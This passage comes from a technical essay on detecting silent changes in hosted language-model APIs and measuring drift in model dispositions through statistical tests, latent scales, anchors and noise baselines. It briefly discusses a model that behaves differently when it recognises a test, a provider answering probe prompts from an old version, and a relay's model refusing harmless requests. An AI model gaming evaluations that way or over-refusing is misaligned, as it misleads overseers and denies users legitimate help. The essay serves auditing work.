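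If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm. With six new answers, the chance falls to about 3%. If the tie has broken and only one token remains, the test will almost certainly detect it, because 50 reference answers will nearly always include both tokens. In practice, the test uses three new answers to each of five border inputs and averages the differences. On altered versions of nine open-weight models, it reached an accuracy of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year.

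They also monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes is publicly confirmed. According to its changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, on January 29, 2026. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin says small changes are fine but providers should disclose them so that users can check whether their applications still work.

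### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer answers. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the API under test. The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model or the same API at an earlier date. For any two answers to one prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

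average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. If the API serves something else, answers from different sets will match less often than answers from the same set. The statistic is a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, a general measure of the distance between two distributions.

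With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some providers add to text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

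The most recent large test of live services covered relays, third-party companies that forward requests to a provider's API, often at a discount. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, it used 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. It asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, then flagged relays whose share of correct answers differed too much from the official API's.

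The method flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that cheaper relays are worse. The method also misses partial substitution by a related model. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, it raised a flag only 4% of the time.

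Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven of them gained or lost a flag. These changes are hard to interpret because the study has no rerun baseline, a measure of how often an unchanged model gets a different result when the same test is repeated. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no dedicated retest of the official API against itself. The official API's share of correct answers to the Astra questions varied between 95.2% and 99.2% across collections. Three of the five lost flags had rested on differences of less than 9 percentage points, so noise may well explain them.

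Noise is less likely to explain the largest shifts. One relay's version of GPT-6 Astra was 2 points more accurate than the official one in the first round and 25 points less accurate in the second. Some of its later answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but other answers to the same question were correct. The relay may have begun sending some requests to an older model, but the test can't show this because changed instructions or settings can also lower accuracy.

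### What a detected change means

The most sensitive of these methods reveal the least about behavior. Log probability tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning on one conversation, a change users would rarely notice. One of the 37 suspected changes on live services probably came from the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. The tokens changed, but their probabilities stayed the same. An alarm like this misleads someone tracking a disposition such as refusing or flattering, even though something did change.

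A positive result on one kind of prompt doesn't show what an update was for, even when the test uses longer answers. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, their test detected the change from the way the model continued Wikipedia articles. Among the live endpoints, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test.

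A change in settings can also trigger an alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests which model a relay, a service that forwards users' requests, is serving. It asks the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because each model picks some options more often than other models do. The test takes 250 requests, costs less than five cents, and is good at telling 16 models apart. But a relay that overrides the user's settings can fail the test even when it serves the right model.

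Testers can also miss changes in disposition if they use the wrong prompts. The prompt "x" would not reveal a change to a biology filter like Claude Fable 5's, or to a router that redirects only distressed users. A provider could also recognize a request this unusual and answer it from the old version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids conspicuous requests, but the tester has to run a genuine copy of the model, which is impossible for closed models.

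These objections apply less to tests of a particular behavior. Richter and colleagues' test gives a positive result only if the scores for the chosen behavior change. Gao and colleagues note that a tester can replace their count of matching tokens with another feature, such as whether an answer is correct. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly compares how often two AI agent services choose each available tool. A tester could also compare how often two versions of a model take a side. Some of the cost advantage would disappear, since this needs full answers and a way to score them.

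Even when a test for change targets the right disposition, it doesn't track the level of that disposition across versions. If version 2 differs from version 1, and version 3 differs from version 2 by the same amount, version 3 may have returned to version 1's level or moved farther from it. Both comparisons give a positive result in either case. The gambler's wealth doesn't measure the size of a change, because a small change tested with many prompts can produce as much wealth as a large one tested with few. It is easier to make the test show direction. Li runs one bet that the judge has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient, so an alarm shows which way the judge moved.

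A tolerance also causes problems when changes accumulate. Suppose a tester ignores changes of up to 5 points, and each of ten updates makes a model 3 points more likely to flatter. Comparing neighboring versions would detect nothing, even though the model had moved 30 points in total. Comparing every version with the first would reveal the shift, but once the total passed 5 points, the test would keep giving the same positive result and wouldn't show what later updates did.

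The date of an alarm can also be misleading, because the gambler loses money before a change and has to win it back afterward. Suppose the versions in the earlier example behave alike for 500 questions, apart from chance differences on 10% of questions in each direction. A gambler who kept making the same bet would be down to about $0.0002, and would then need about 350 questions to detect case B instead of 90. A network that learns to bet less in quiet periods would lose less, but the alarm would still be delayed.

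After a long quiet period, a betting-based test can lose its ability to respond to a change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) partly solves this problem with *e-detectors*, which combine betting with older methods for finding the point at which a stream of data changed. In exchange, e-detectors usually guarantee a long average time between false alarms rather than a small chance of ever having one. Farran estimates the date of the change separately from the date of the alarm.

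### An alarm that starts an evaluation

Supporters of direct testing can accept most of these criticisms, because they don't present the tests as a full account of behavior. Richter and colleagues describe theirs as a screening tool that would make later evaluations more targeted. Chauvin and colleagues propose following up alerts from log probability tracking with a more thorough investigation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats monitoring after release as a necessary addition to pre-release evaluation.

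On this view, a cheap test detects when a model may have changed, and a latent scale then shows what changed and by how much. At 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a tester who ran the full set of questions only after an alarm would run it about once a year for each service, instead of 52 times with weekly testing. The money saved could pay for more questions, which would make each estimate of θ more precise. The alarms would also help the analyst decide when θ is likely to have jumped, as known release dates would. An outsider who knows the date of a change can also look for it in the provider's changelog, which is how the redirect at Together AI came to light.

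In the second round of the relay study, Wu and colleagues flagged one relay's version of Claude Opus 5 because it gave fewer correct answers than the official version. It had refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official version had refused one. Excluding the refusals removed the difference. The test was designed to measure knowledge, but it had detected a change in the disposition to refuse, which a tester could now measure directly with a set of questions that test for refusals.

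This arrangement still depends on the screening test to detect the changes that matter. Testers would therefore have to include prompts that reach the filters and routers they care about, and run some full evaluations on a schedule even when the screening test detects no change.

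## The case that versions cannot be compared on one scale

Placing versions on a latent scale assumes that each version has a position, that one number can describe that position, and that the questions measure the same thing in every version. Sceptics challenge all three. A tester can check the first two by collecting more data, but no amount of data can fully confirm the third.

### A position that depends on the prompt

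Aldahoul and colleagues, who placed 43 models on the scales of legislators, justices and voters, don't think that a language model has a single political position. Political scientists usually assume that a judge has one such position, or ideal point, in a given term and that each vote is noisy evidence of it. Aldahoul and colleagues instead describe a model as having a "family of conditional response distributions", which depend on its role, instructions and settings. On this view, a model answering as a voter and the same model answering as a judge are almost two different respondents. GLM 5 Turbo's contrasting ranks on bills and on the survey fit this view, but the questions changed along with the role, so the role may not fully explain the difference.

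To find out how much the prompt matters, the researchers gave the models 92 survey questions under five alternative prompts. Three kept the role of a voter but changed the verb, for example from "pretend" to "imagine". One dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They compared the answers with those from the original prompt using Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

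κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means every answer matches, and a κ of 0 means the answers match no more often than chance. Suppose a model supports 60% of the policies and opposes 40% under both prompts. Two unrelated sets of answers with that split would match on 52% of the policies (0.6² + 0.4²). A κ of 0.7 would then mean the answers matched on about 86%.

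The average κ was about 0.7 for the three rewordings and about the same with no role. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the choice of verb hardly affects their results. That is reasonable for comparing models that differ widely, but less reassuring for tracking drift. In the example, rewording the prompt changes 14% of the answers, almost as many as the 15% that differed between versions in case A of the earlier example. Random variation between runs explains little of this, since repeats of an identical prompt had a median agreement above 0.95 on a similar measure.

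Asking for an answer "as an LLM" had the largest effect. Several models refused to take positions, although the average κ was still above 0.6. These averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every prompt. Leaving out the other ten probably makes the models look more consistent than they are. It also removes refusals that someone tracking how readily a model takes a side would need to count.

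A model's scores can also depend on the language of the test. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. Each model's profile was reproducible enough to identify the model, but switching languages could raise one trait and lower another in the same model. It also changed which questions the models answered, with about 17% of items lacking a valid answer in English and 9% in Chinese. The share of items without a valid answer also differed between related models, at 10.9% for GPT-5.4 and 4.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. If an update had a similar effect, scores for the old and new versions would be based on different sets of questions.

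Someone who wants to compare versions can reply that a model doesn't need a single position as long as the prompt stays the same. Write the position of version *t* in role *r* as

θ(t, r) = μ(t) + ρ(r) + δ(t, r)

where μ is the version's general position, ρ is the effect of the role on every version, and δ is whatever is peculiar to that version in that role. Comparing two versions in the same role cancels ρ but leaves δ. The table shows why that matters.

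| | Position as an assistant | Position as a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Version 2, if the role has the same effect | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Version 2, if the role has a different effect | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the role has the same effect on both versions, a tester will find a shift of 0.5 with either prompt. Otherwise, a tester who uses only the voter prompt will find no change, even though the model behaves differently for ordinary users. For example, GPT-4 largely stopped answering opinion questions between March and June 2023, but a tester who had asked both snapshots to play a voter might have missed this.

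The prompt checks by Aldahoul and colleagues show that prompts affect answers, but they do not measure δ between successive versions of one product. A tester can estimate δ by asking each version the same questions under several prompts, including one with no role. One number can describe the shifts if they agree across prompts; otherwise, the tester can still compare the versions separately in each role.

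### Opposite shifts that cancel out

Even with a fixed prompt, an update may move a model in different directions on different topics. Suppose a test has 50 questions about the economy and 50 about crime, and a score of 1 means a conservative answer. Every question has α = 0 and β = 1 in the voting model's equation, and version 2 moves right by 0.5 on the economy and left by 0.5 on crime.

| | Conservative answers on the economy | Conservative answers on crime | All questions | Estimated θ |
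|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Version 2 | 69% | 31% | 50% | 0 |

A tester who looked only at θ would conclude that nothing had changed. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models do hold a mix of positions. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, so its overall score doesn't show the large difference between topics.

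There is also some direct evidence that parts of a model's behavior can change separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the moral judgments a hosted model gave in June and August under the same pinned name. One component of its bias toward "yes" or "no" halved, while a closely related component stayed the same. The paper concludes that a single summary statistic can hide drift entirely.

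The statistical problem is easier to see in a much larger study of capabilities. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 reasoning questions. In an ordinary item response model for capabilities, a model with a higher θ is more likely to answer every question correctly. Luo and colleagues relax this by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map:

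log odds of a correct answer = θ + easiness − distance

*Easiness* is a property of the question, and *distance* is how far the model is from the question on the map. Two models with the same θ can therefore do well on different questions.

Two models, one derived from Microsoft's Phi and the other from DeepSeek, differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. That number alone doesn't rule out a single scale, since two equally capable models would often differ by chance on questions of medium difficulty. The pattern across tasks is better evidence against one. The Phi model scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model scored 56% on both.

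Some of the differences came from the models' preferences for certain answers. On one task, a model got all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "No" wrong, while another model did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51% overall. The same problem arose in the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such preferences from every model's score, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

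These models were unrelated, and successive versions of one product are probably more alike. The map also improved predictions only modestly. In a separate analysis of 100 models, it reduced the error in predicting withheld answers by about 6% after the researchers accounted for tasks and answer preferences.

Researchers who study courts also disagree about whether justices can be compared on one scale. In *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, Lauderdale and Clark (2012) looked at 175 divided cases from October 1967 to May 1969. Hugo Black was the most conservative justice in the 91 cases about criminal procedure and civil rights, but the third most liberal in the other 84. A single scale has to place him somewhere between those positions. Over a longer period, they predicted votes significantly better when they let justices' positions vary by legal issue as well as over time.

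A single scale can also make a shift look smaller than it was. Justice Robert Jackson spent a year as a prosecutor at Nuremberg, and historians disagree about whether he became more conservative afterward. Ho and Morse (2017), in *New Measurement Technologies*, find that he moved to the right, but suspect that the overall estimate hides a larger move on economic regulation. They caution that the data are too limited to be sure.

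In defense of a single scale, *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) notes that most studies of courts find one main dimension. It also gives exceptions, such as Catalonia's constitutional court, where researchers needed a second dimension for disputes over sovereignty. The statistics also don't show what a dimension means. A study of Norway's Supreme Court concluded that its judges differed in how far they deferred to the government, not along left-right lines. Similarly, a scale built from questions about taking sides might actually measure a model's general caution.

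The evidence on AI models suggests using several scales, each covering one area, as a compromise between a single scale and a complex model with many dimensions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used a separate scale for each of six capability benchmarks because this worked better than one scale for all six or a statistical model with several dimensions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to dispositions, with questions on self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. Graham and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also supports using a broader political scale, because training on economic questions shifted answers on most other topics in the same direction.

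Using several scales makes each estimate less precise. With 100 questions of the kind in the table, each asked once, the standard error of θ is about 0.13. It rises to 0.18 with 50 questions per topic and to 0.28 with five topics of 20 questions each. With a standard error of 0.28, a shift of 0.5 between two versions would be hard to distinguish from noise unless each question were asked several times. A tester could fit one scale first and divide it only where the results differ by topic. In the example, the 38-point difference between version 2's answers on the economy and crime is about four times its standard error, so a simple comparison of topics would reveal the problem.

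### When a question measures something else

The most serious objection is that an update can change what a question measures. In an example from *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. If this happens between two versions, their scores may look comparable but measure different dispositions.

The technical requirement is measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

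F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here *X* is an answer, ξ is the trait, *y* is a particular level of it, *g* is the group a respondent belongs to, and *F* is the distribution of answers. For respondents with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers should not depend on the group. If the groups are versions, two versions with the same willingness to take a side should be equally likely to take one on any given question. In the voting model, α and β for each question must be the same for both versions.

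Researchers also use weaker forms of invariance, such as metric invariance, in which β stays the same but α can differ between groups. This is too weak for tracking a version's position. Suppose version 2's θ rises by 0.5. The probability of every answer would be the same if θ had stayed the same and each question's α had risen by 0.5β. The tester therefore has to assume that at least some questions still work as before. The tester can learn from the answers that questions have changed relative to one another, but not that they have all changed together.

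Studies that give human questionnaires to AI models show that invariance can fail badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a test by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. *GYROval* (2026) describes a comparison of 56 models with people on 29 questionnaires. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

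These failures arose in comparisons between people and models, and successive versions of a model are probably more alike. But an update can change how readily a model agrees, just as the update to GPT-4 reversed its default guess about whether a number is prime. A tester can guard against this by wording half of the questions so that "yes" shows the disposition and the other half so that "no" does. A general increase in "yes" answers would then raise the score on one half and lower it on the other.

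A study of translated tests measured how often individual questions stop being comparable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 103 models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, in English and six other languages. For each language, they did the following:

1. They chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.
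2. They used the anchors to align that language's difficulty scale with the English one, which removed any general effect of the language.
3. They tested whether each remaining question was still easier or harder than in English. Psychologists call such a difference *differential item functioning*.

On average, 32% of the tested questions worked differently from their English versions. The share ranged from 21% to 69% and was highest for Swahili. On a set of math word problems, the average was 48%. Across both tests, the questions that worked differently changed a model's chance of answering correctly by about 38 percentage points.

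This is an analogy, and the percentages don't measure how many questions an update would affect. Dhar and colleagues changed the text and kept the models fixed, which is the reverse of what a tester tracking drift does. All of their models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently even across languages. A tester can still use their method by choosing anchor questions, aligning two versions on them, and looking for other questions that shifted too far. Dhar and colleagues had about 100 models for every language, and the tester may have only two versions, but the tester can ask each version the same question many times. With 50 answers from each, the standard error of the difference between the two response rates is at most 10 percentage points, so a 38-point shift would be obvious.

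Some researchers reply that strict invariance is too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* reports that Welzel, who created a widely used index of human values, rejects it, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that violating it distorts conclusions. Only the index's questions on subjects such as abortion are invariant across countries. The fact that people already use imperfect scales does little to justify any particular comparison, but it suggests looking for the questions that are invariant before discarding the whole scale.

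### Leaked, saturated and recognized tests

An update can make some test questions invalid in predictable ways. If a test is public, its questions can leak into the training data for later versions. A model may then have memorized the answers to a capability test. Questions about dispositions have no correct answers to memorize, but training data could still teach a model how to respond to a particular question.

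Suppose a version with θ = 0 is asked 100 questions, all with α = 0 and β = 1, and takes a side on half of them. Twenty of the questions leak, and the next version learns to decline those 20 but is otherwise unchanged. The response rate falls from 50% to 40%, which the tester would read as a drop of 0.25 in θ. The other 80 questions show no change, so a tester who had kept some questions private could catch the mistake. But private questions don't stay completely private, because the provider receives a copy whenever the tester sends them through its API.

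A second problem is saturation. Once a version answers nearly every opinion question, the test can't measure much further increase. GPT-4 answered nearly all of them in March 2023, so the test could have shown a large decrease, as it did, but hardly any increase. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* shows how quickly the useful questions change as a model improves. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions on one benchmark were very easy ones at the start and very hard ones at the end. The paper therefore proposes choosing questions that suit the model's current level.

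A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose both versions flatter ordinary users 30% of the time. Version 2 recognizes 60% of the test prompts and flatters on only 10% of those. Its rate on the test is then 18%, a drop of 12 points, though users would see no change. Anchor questions don't help if the model recognizes those as well. The tester would need prompts that resemble ordinary conversations to check whether they show the same drop.

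Private questions, harder questions and more natural prompts all require the tester to change the test over time. This makes it harder to tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the questions. Court researchers face this problem every year.

### How a changing docket misleads court scores

The Supreme Court hears different cases each term. In the American Political Science Association's *Law & Courts Newsletter* (2021), the political scientist Michael Bailey compares this to a final exam on which students do better than the year before. The students may know more, or the exam may be easier. Similarly, more conservative votes may mean that the justices have moved right or that the cut points, the ideological positions that separate liberal from conservative votes in each case, have moved left.

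The votes fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the model's assumptions. Martin and Quinn's model assumes that a justice's position changes only a little each term, and that the cases in every term come from the same distribution. Suppose the cut points move left and stay there for ten years. Attributing this to the cases requires ten years of unusual cases. Attributing it to the justices requires only one period of movement, after which they stay in their new positions. The model will therefore tend to attribute the shift to the justices. This makes the scores less reliable than Epstein and her coauthors suggested in 2007, when they wrote that the model would attribute a shared shift to the cases.

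The main example is the 1972 term, when the Martin-Quinn scores put the Court's median justice farther right than in any other term between 1937 and 2009. As Lauderdale and Clark point out, the Court recognized a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* that term, by seven votes to two. The same scores make the median justice of the 2005 term the most liberal since 1968, which few observers would accept. One famous case doesn't establish where the Court stood, but the assumption about cases would produce both results if the docket had shifted.

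Bailey's alternative adds evidence from outside the votes. *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* (Bailey, 2007) introduced a method based on bridging observations, which connect one period or institution with another. The data set in *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) covers 1950 to 2020 and includes three kinds of bridging observations with close parallels in AI testing.

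| Bridging observation | Number in the data | Parallel for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A justice's opinion takes a position on an earlier case | 2,380 | A new version answers an old question |
| One case is known to be more conservative or liberal than another | 360 | One request is clearly riskier than another |
| A member of Congress takes a position on a Court case | 42,415 | Another company's model answers the same question |

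The second kind relies on logic. For example, upholding the death penalty for 16-year-olds is a more conservative decision than upholding it for 18-year-olds, so the cut point for the case about 16-year-olds must be farther right. A tester could write similar pairs of requests, such as one asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and another asking how to make the mixture as harmful as possible. A model that answers the second should also answer the first. If a new version answers the second but refuses the first, the two requests no longer measure the same disposition in the way the tester intended.

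With bridging observations included, the Court still moves right in the early 1970s, but it remains fairly liberal and faces an unusually liberal set of cases. The Court of 2020 is also relatively conservative by historical standards on Bailey's scores, but moderate on the Martin-Quinn scores. The two sets of scores correlate fairly well for individual justices, so the dispute is mostly about comparisons over long periods.

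Bailey's estimates require researchers to decide which cases are comparable and what a justice's remark about an old case implies, and to assume that a later statement is as good a guide as a vote would have been. AI testers can avoid much of this interpretation by asking each new version the old questions directly.

### Frozen models and fixed questions as anchors

A shift that all respondents share cannot be detected if the test changes to offset it. Suppose every β is 1 and, over a year, every current model becomes more willing to take sides, so average θ rises from 0 to 0.5. Over the same year, testers replace all their questions with ones that make taking a side less likely, so α falls from 0 to −0.5.

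| | Takes a side in year 1, old questions | Takes a side in year 2, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | 50% | 50% |
| A frozen model with θ = 0 | 50% | 31% |

The first row alone doesn't reveal that anything changed. But the frozen model can't have changed, so its lower rate must come from the new questions, which implies that their α is −0.5. The current models still take a side half the time on those questions, so the models' θ must have risen by 0.5.

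Votes on unchanged models have revealed such a shift among human judges. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. Their data included 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed versions between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise persisted after the researchers accounted for prompt types and website changes, and it also appeared when they tracked the same voters over time. They conclude that people had become harder to please.

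Across the whole site, the share of these votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Rising standards had almost exactly canceled the improvement, and this was visible only from the frozen models. For each frozen model, Chen and colleagues used the other frozen models to estimate each month's change in standards, then subtracted it. This reduced the average trend for a frozen model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A tester could use the same calculation to correct for a change in the test.

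Open-weight models are the most practical anchors. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that open weights make a stable version possible but don't guarantee one, since the developer may update or withdraw the files. Testers should therefore save their own copy. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is riskier, as almost all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in live services affected open-weight models. Using several anchors from different developers is also safer, because a single anchor may score unusually low on the new questions for reasons specific to that model, and the tester would then mistake the low score for a change in the test.

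Frozen models can't show whether a new version interprets a question differently. If a question leaks into version 2's training data, for example, the frozen models will still answer it as before. To catch this, the tester needs a fixed set of private questions in several formats, some worded in reverse, and has to check whether version 2 shifts by about the same amount on all of them. A similar shift across the set makes a real change in the disposition more likely, because leaks and a tendency to agree would rarely affect every question equally. However, a model that recognized every question as a test could still produce the same pattern.

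Anchors also keep errors from building up over a long series of tests. If each year's test is linked only to the previous year's, and every link has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error after ten links is about 0.16. A frozen model that takes every test links the first test directly to the latest. But anchors can become uninformative too, because as testers adapt their questions to newer models, an old anchor may give the same answer to nearly every question. Testers therefore have to add newer frozen models while the old ones still answer some questions each way.

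## Telling real change from evaluation noise

Comparing two versions of a model, on a latent scale or directly, requires knowing how much the answers would differ if the model had not changed. Chen and colleagues measured this by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on their 1,506 opinion questions. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March 2023 snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, whereas 27% of answers changed from March to June.

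If the update had changed nothing, the March and June snapshots would have disagreed with each other about as often as each disagreed with itself. They actually disagreed 20 points more often than the larger baseline. If the questions are independent, the standard error of that excess is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 1,506 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,506) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, so the excess is about 15 times its standard error. The questions are not really independent, because an update that changes one answer about immigration, say, will probably change others. But even if every ten questions carried only as much information as one, the standard error would be about 4 points, and chance would still be a poor explanation.

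A rerun baseline applies only to the test and settings that produced it. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, and reruns at a higher temperature would have disagreed more. They also found that 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers to medical exam questions changed, although its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but they give no rerun figure for that exam. The 7.0% baseline may be too low for it, because the model reasoned at length before answering, which gives two runs more chances to diverge. A baseline from two runs in the same hour would also miss any differences between days.

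### Questions, answers and days

Suppose a tester puts the same J questions to two versions, n times a day, and tests each version on D separate days. Each version's score is the share of its answers that show some disposition, such as taking a side. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then roughly

V/J + 2A/(JnD) + 2S/D

where

- V is how much the real change varies from one question to another,
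- A is how much a version's repeated answers to one question vary, and
- S is how much a version's whole score varies from day to day.

Asking each question more often on the same day reduces only the middle term. Adding questions reduces the first two terms, and only adding days reduces the third. The formula does not include changes in an automated grader because they are a bias. A grader that becomes stricter moves every score in the same direction, and more data does not average that out.

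*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for chatbots' brand recommendations and adds a term for prompt wording. A tester who always uses the same wording removes that term, but the result then applies only to that wording.

Whether V matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. V drops out of the first measure, which makes no claim about questions outside the set. Most people who track a disposition want the second, since they care whether a model takes sides more often in general.

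NIST also compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less from question to question, but repeated answers to the same question varied more. A tester with a limited budget would do better to add new questions to the first task and repeat existing questions on the second.

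Using the same questions for both versions removes most of the variation in difficulty. In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one version's score on each question from the other's. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level |
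|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together because each removes a different kind of noise. The gain can be even larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The noise from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the noise from the models' varying answers, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total noise to about a quarter. Successive updates to one product are probably closer to this case than to a comparison between two companies' models.

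### The release-line audit

When nobody has rerun a test, a simulation can provide a rough substitute for the baseline. In July 2026, Fan and colleagues used one in their audit of four open-weight release lines, where scores had changed by an average of 8.0 points between successive generations. Their no-drift reference works as follows:

1. For each release line, benchmark and prompt template, they combine the answers of all three generations into a single rate of correct answers.
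2. They simulate a score for every generation from that one rate, as if each answer were the toss of a weighted coin. By construction, the simulated generations don't differ in any real way.
3. They average the scores over the three prompt templates and calculate the mean absolute difference between neighboring generations.
4. They repeat this 5,000 times.

The simulated differences averaged 2.22 points, and the observed differences were 3.6 times as large. Only one simulation in a thousand averaged more than 3.30 points. When Fan and colleagues kept only the five transitions in which the model's size stayed the same, the observed average was still 7.68 points.

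The reference is only approximate. It understates the noise by treating answers to one question under three templates as independent. If the three templates gave no more information than one, the simulated differences would average about 3.8 points, and the observed ones would still be twice that. The reference also ignores that all the generations answered the same questions, which overstates the noise. Fan and colleagues kept only the number of correct answers for each test, so they couldn't pair the results by question. They therefore present the ratio as a measure of size, not a significance test.

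A true rerun baseline for this audit would probably have been close to zero, because Fan and colleagues ran the models themselves and always took the most probable token. The simulation is better read as an estimate of how much scores would vary with a different choice of questions. The researchers tested only one selection of 200 questions per benchmark.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

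Even at a temperature of zero, most commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open-weight model Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one small difference can alter the rest of an answer.

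The cause begins with rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding 1,230 and 4 first gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model does billions of such additions for every token.

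Thinking Machines found that the order of addition changes mainly with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had assumed that the order was random because a chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last digit. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the parts at the end. The rounding in a tester's results therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the tester can neither see nor control.

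The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" operations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new operations are slower, which gives commercial hosts a reason not to use them. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

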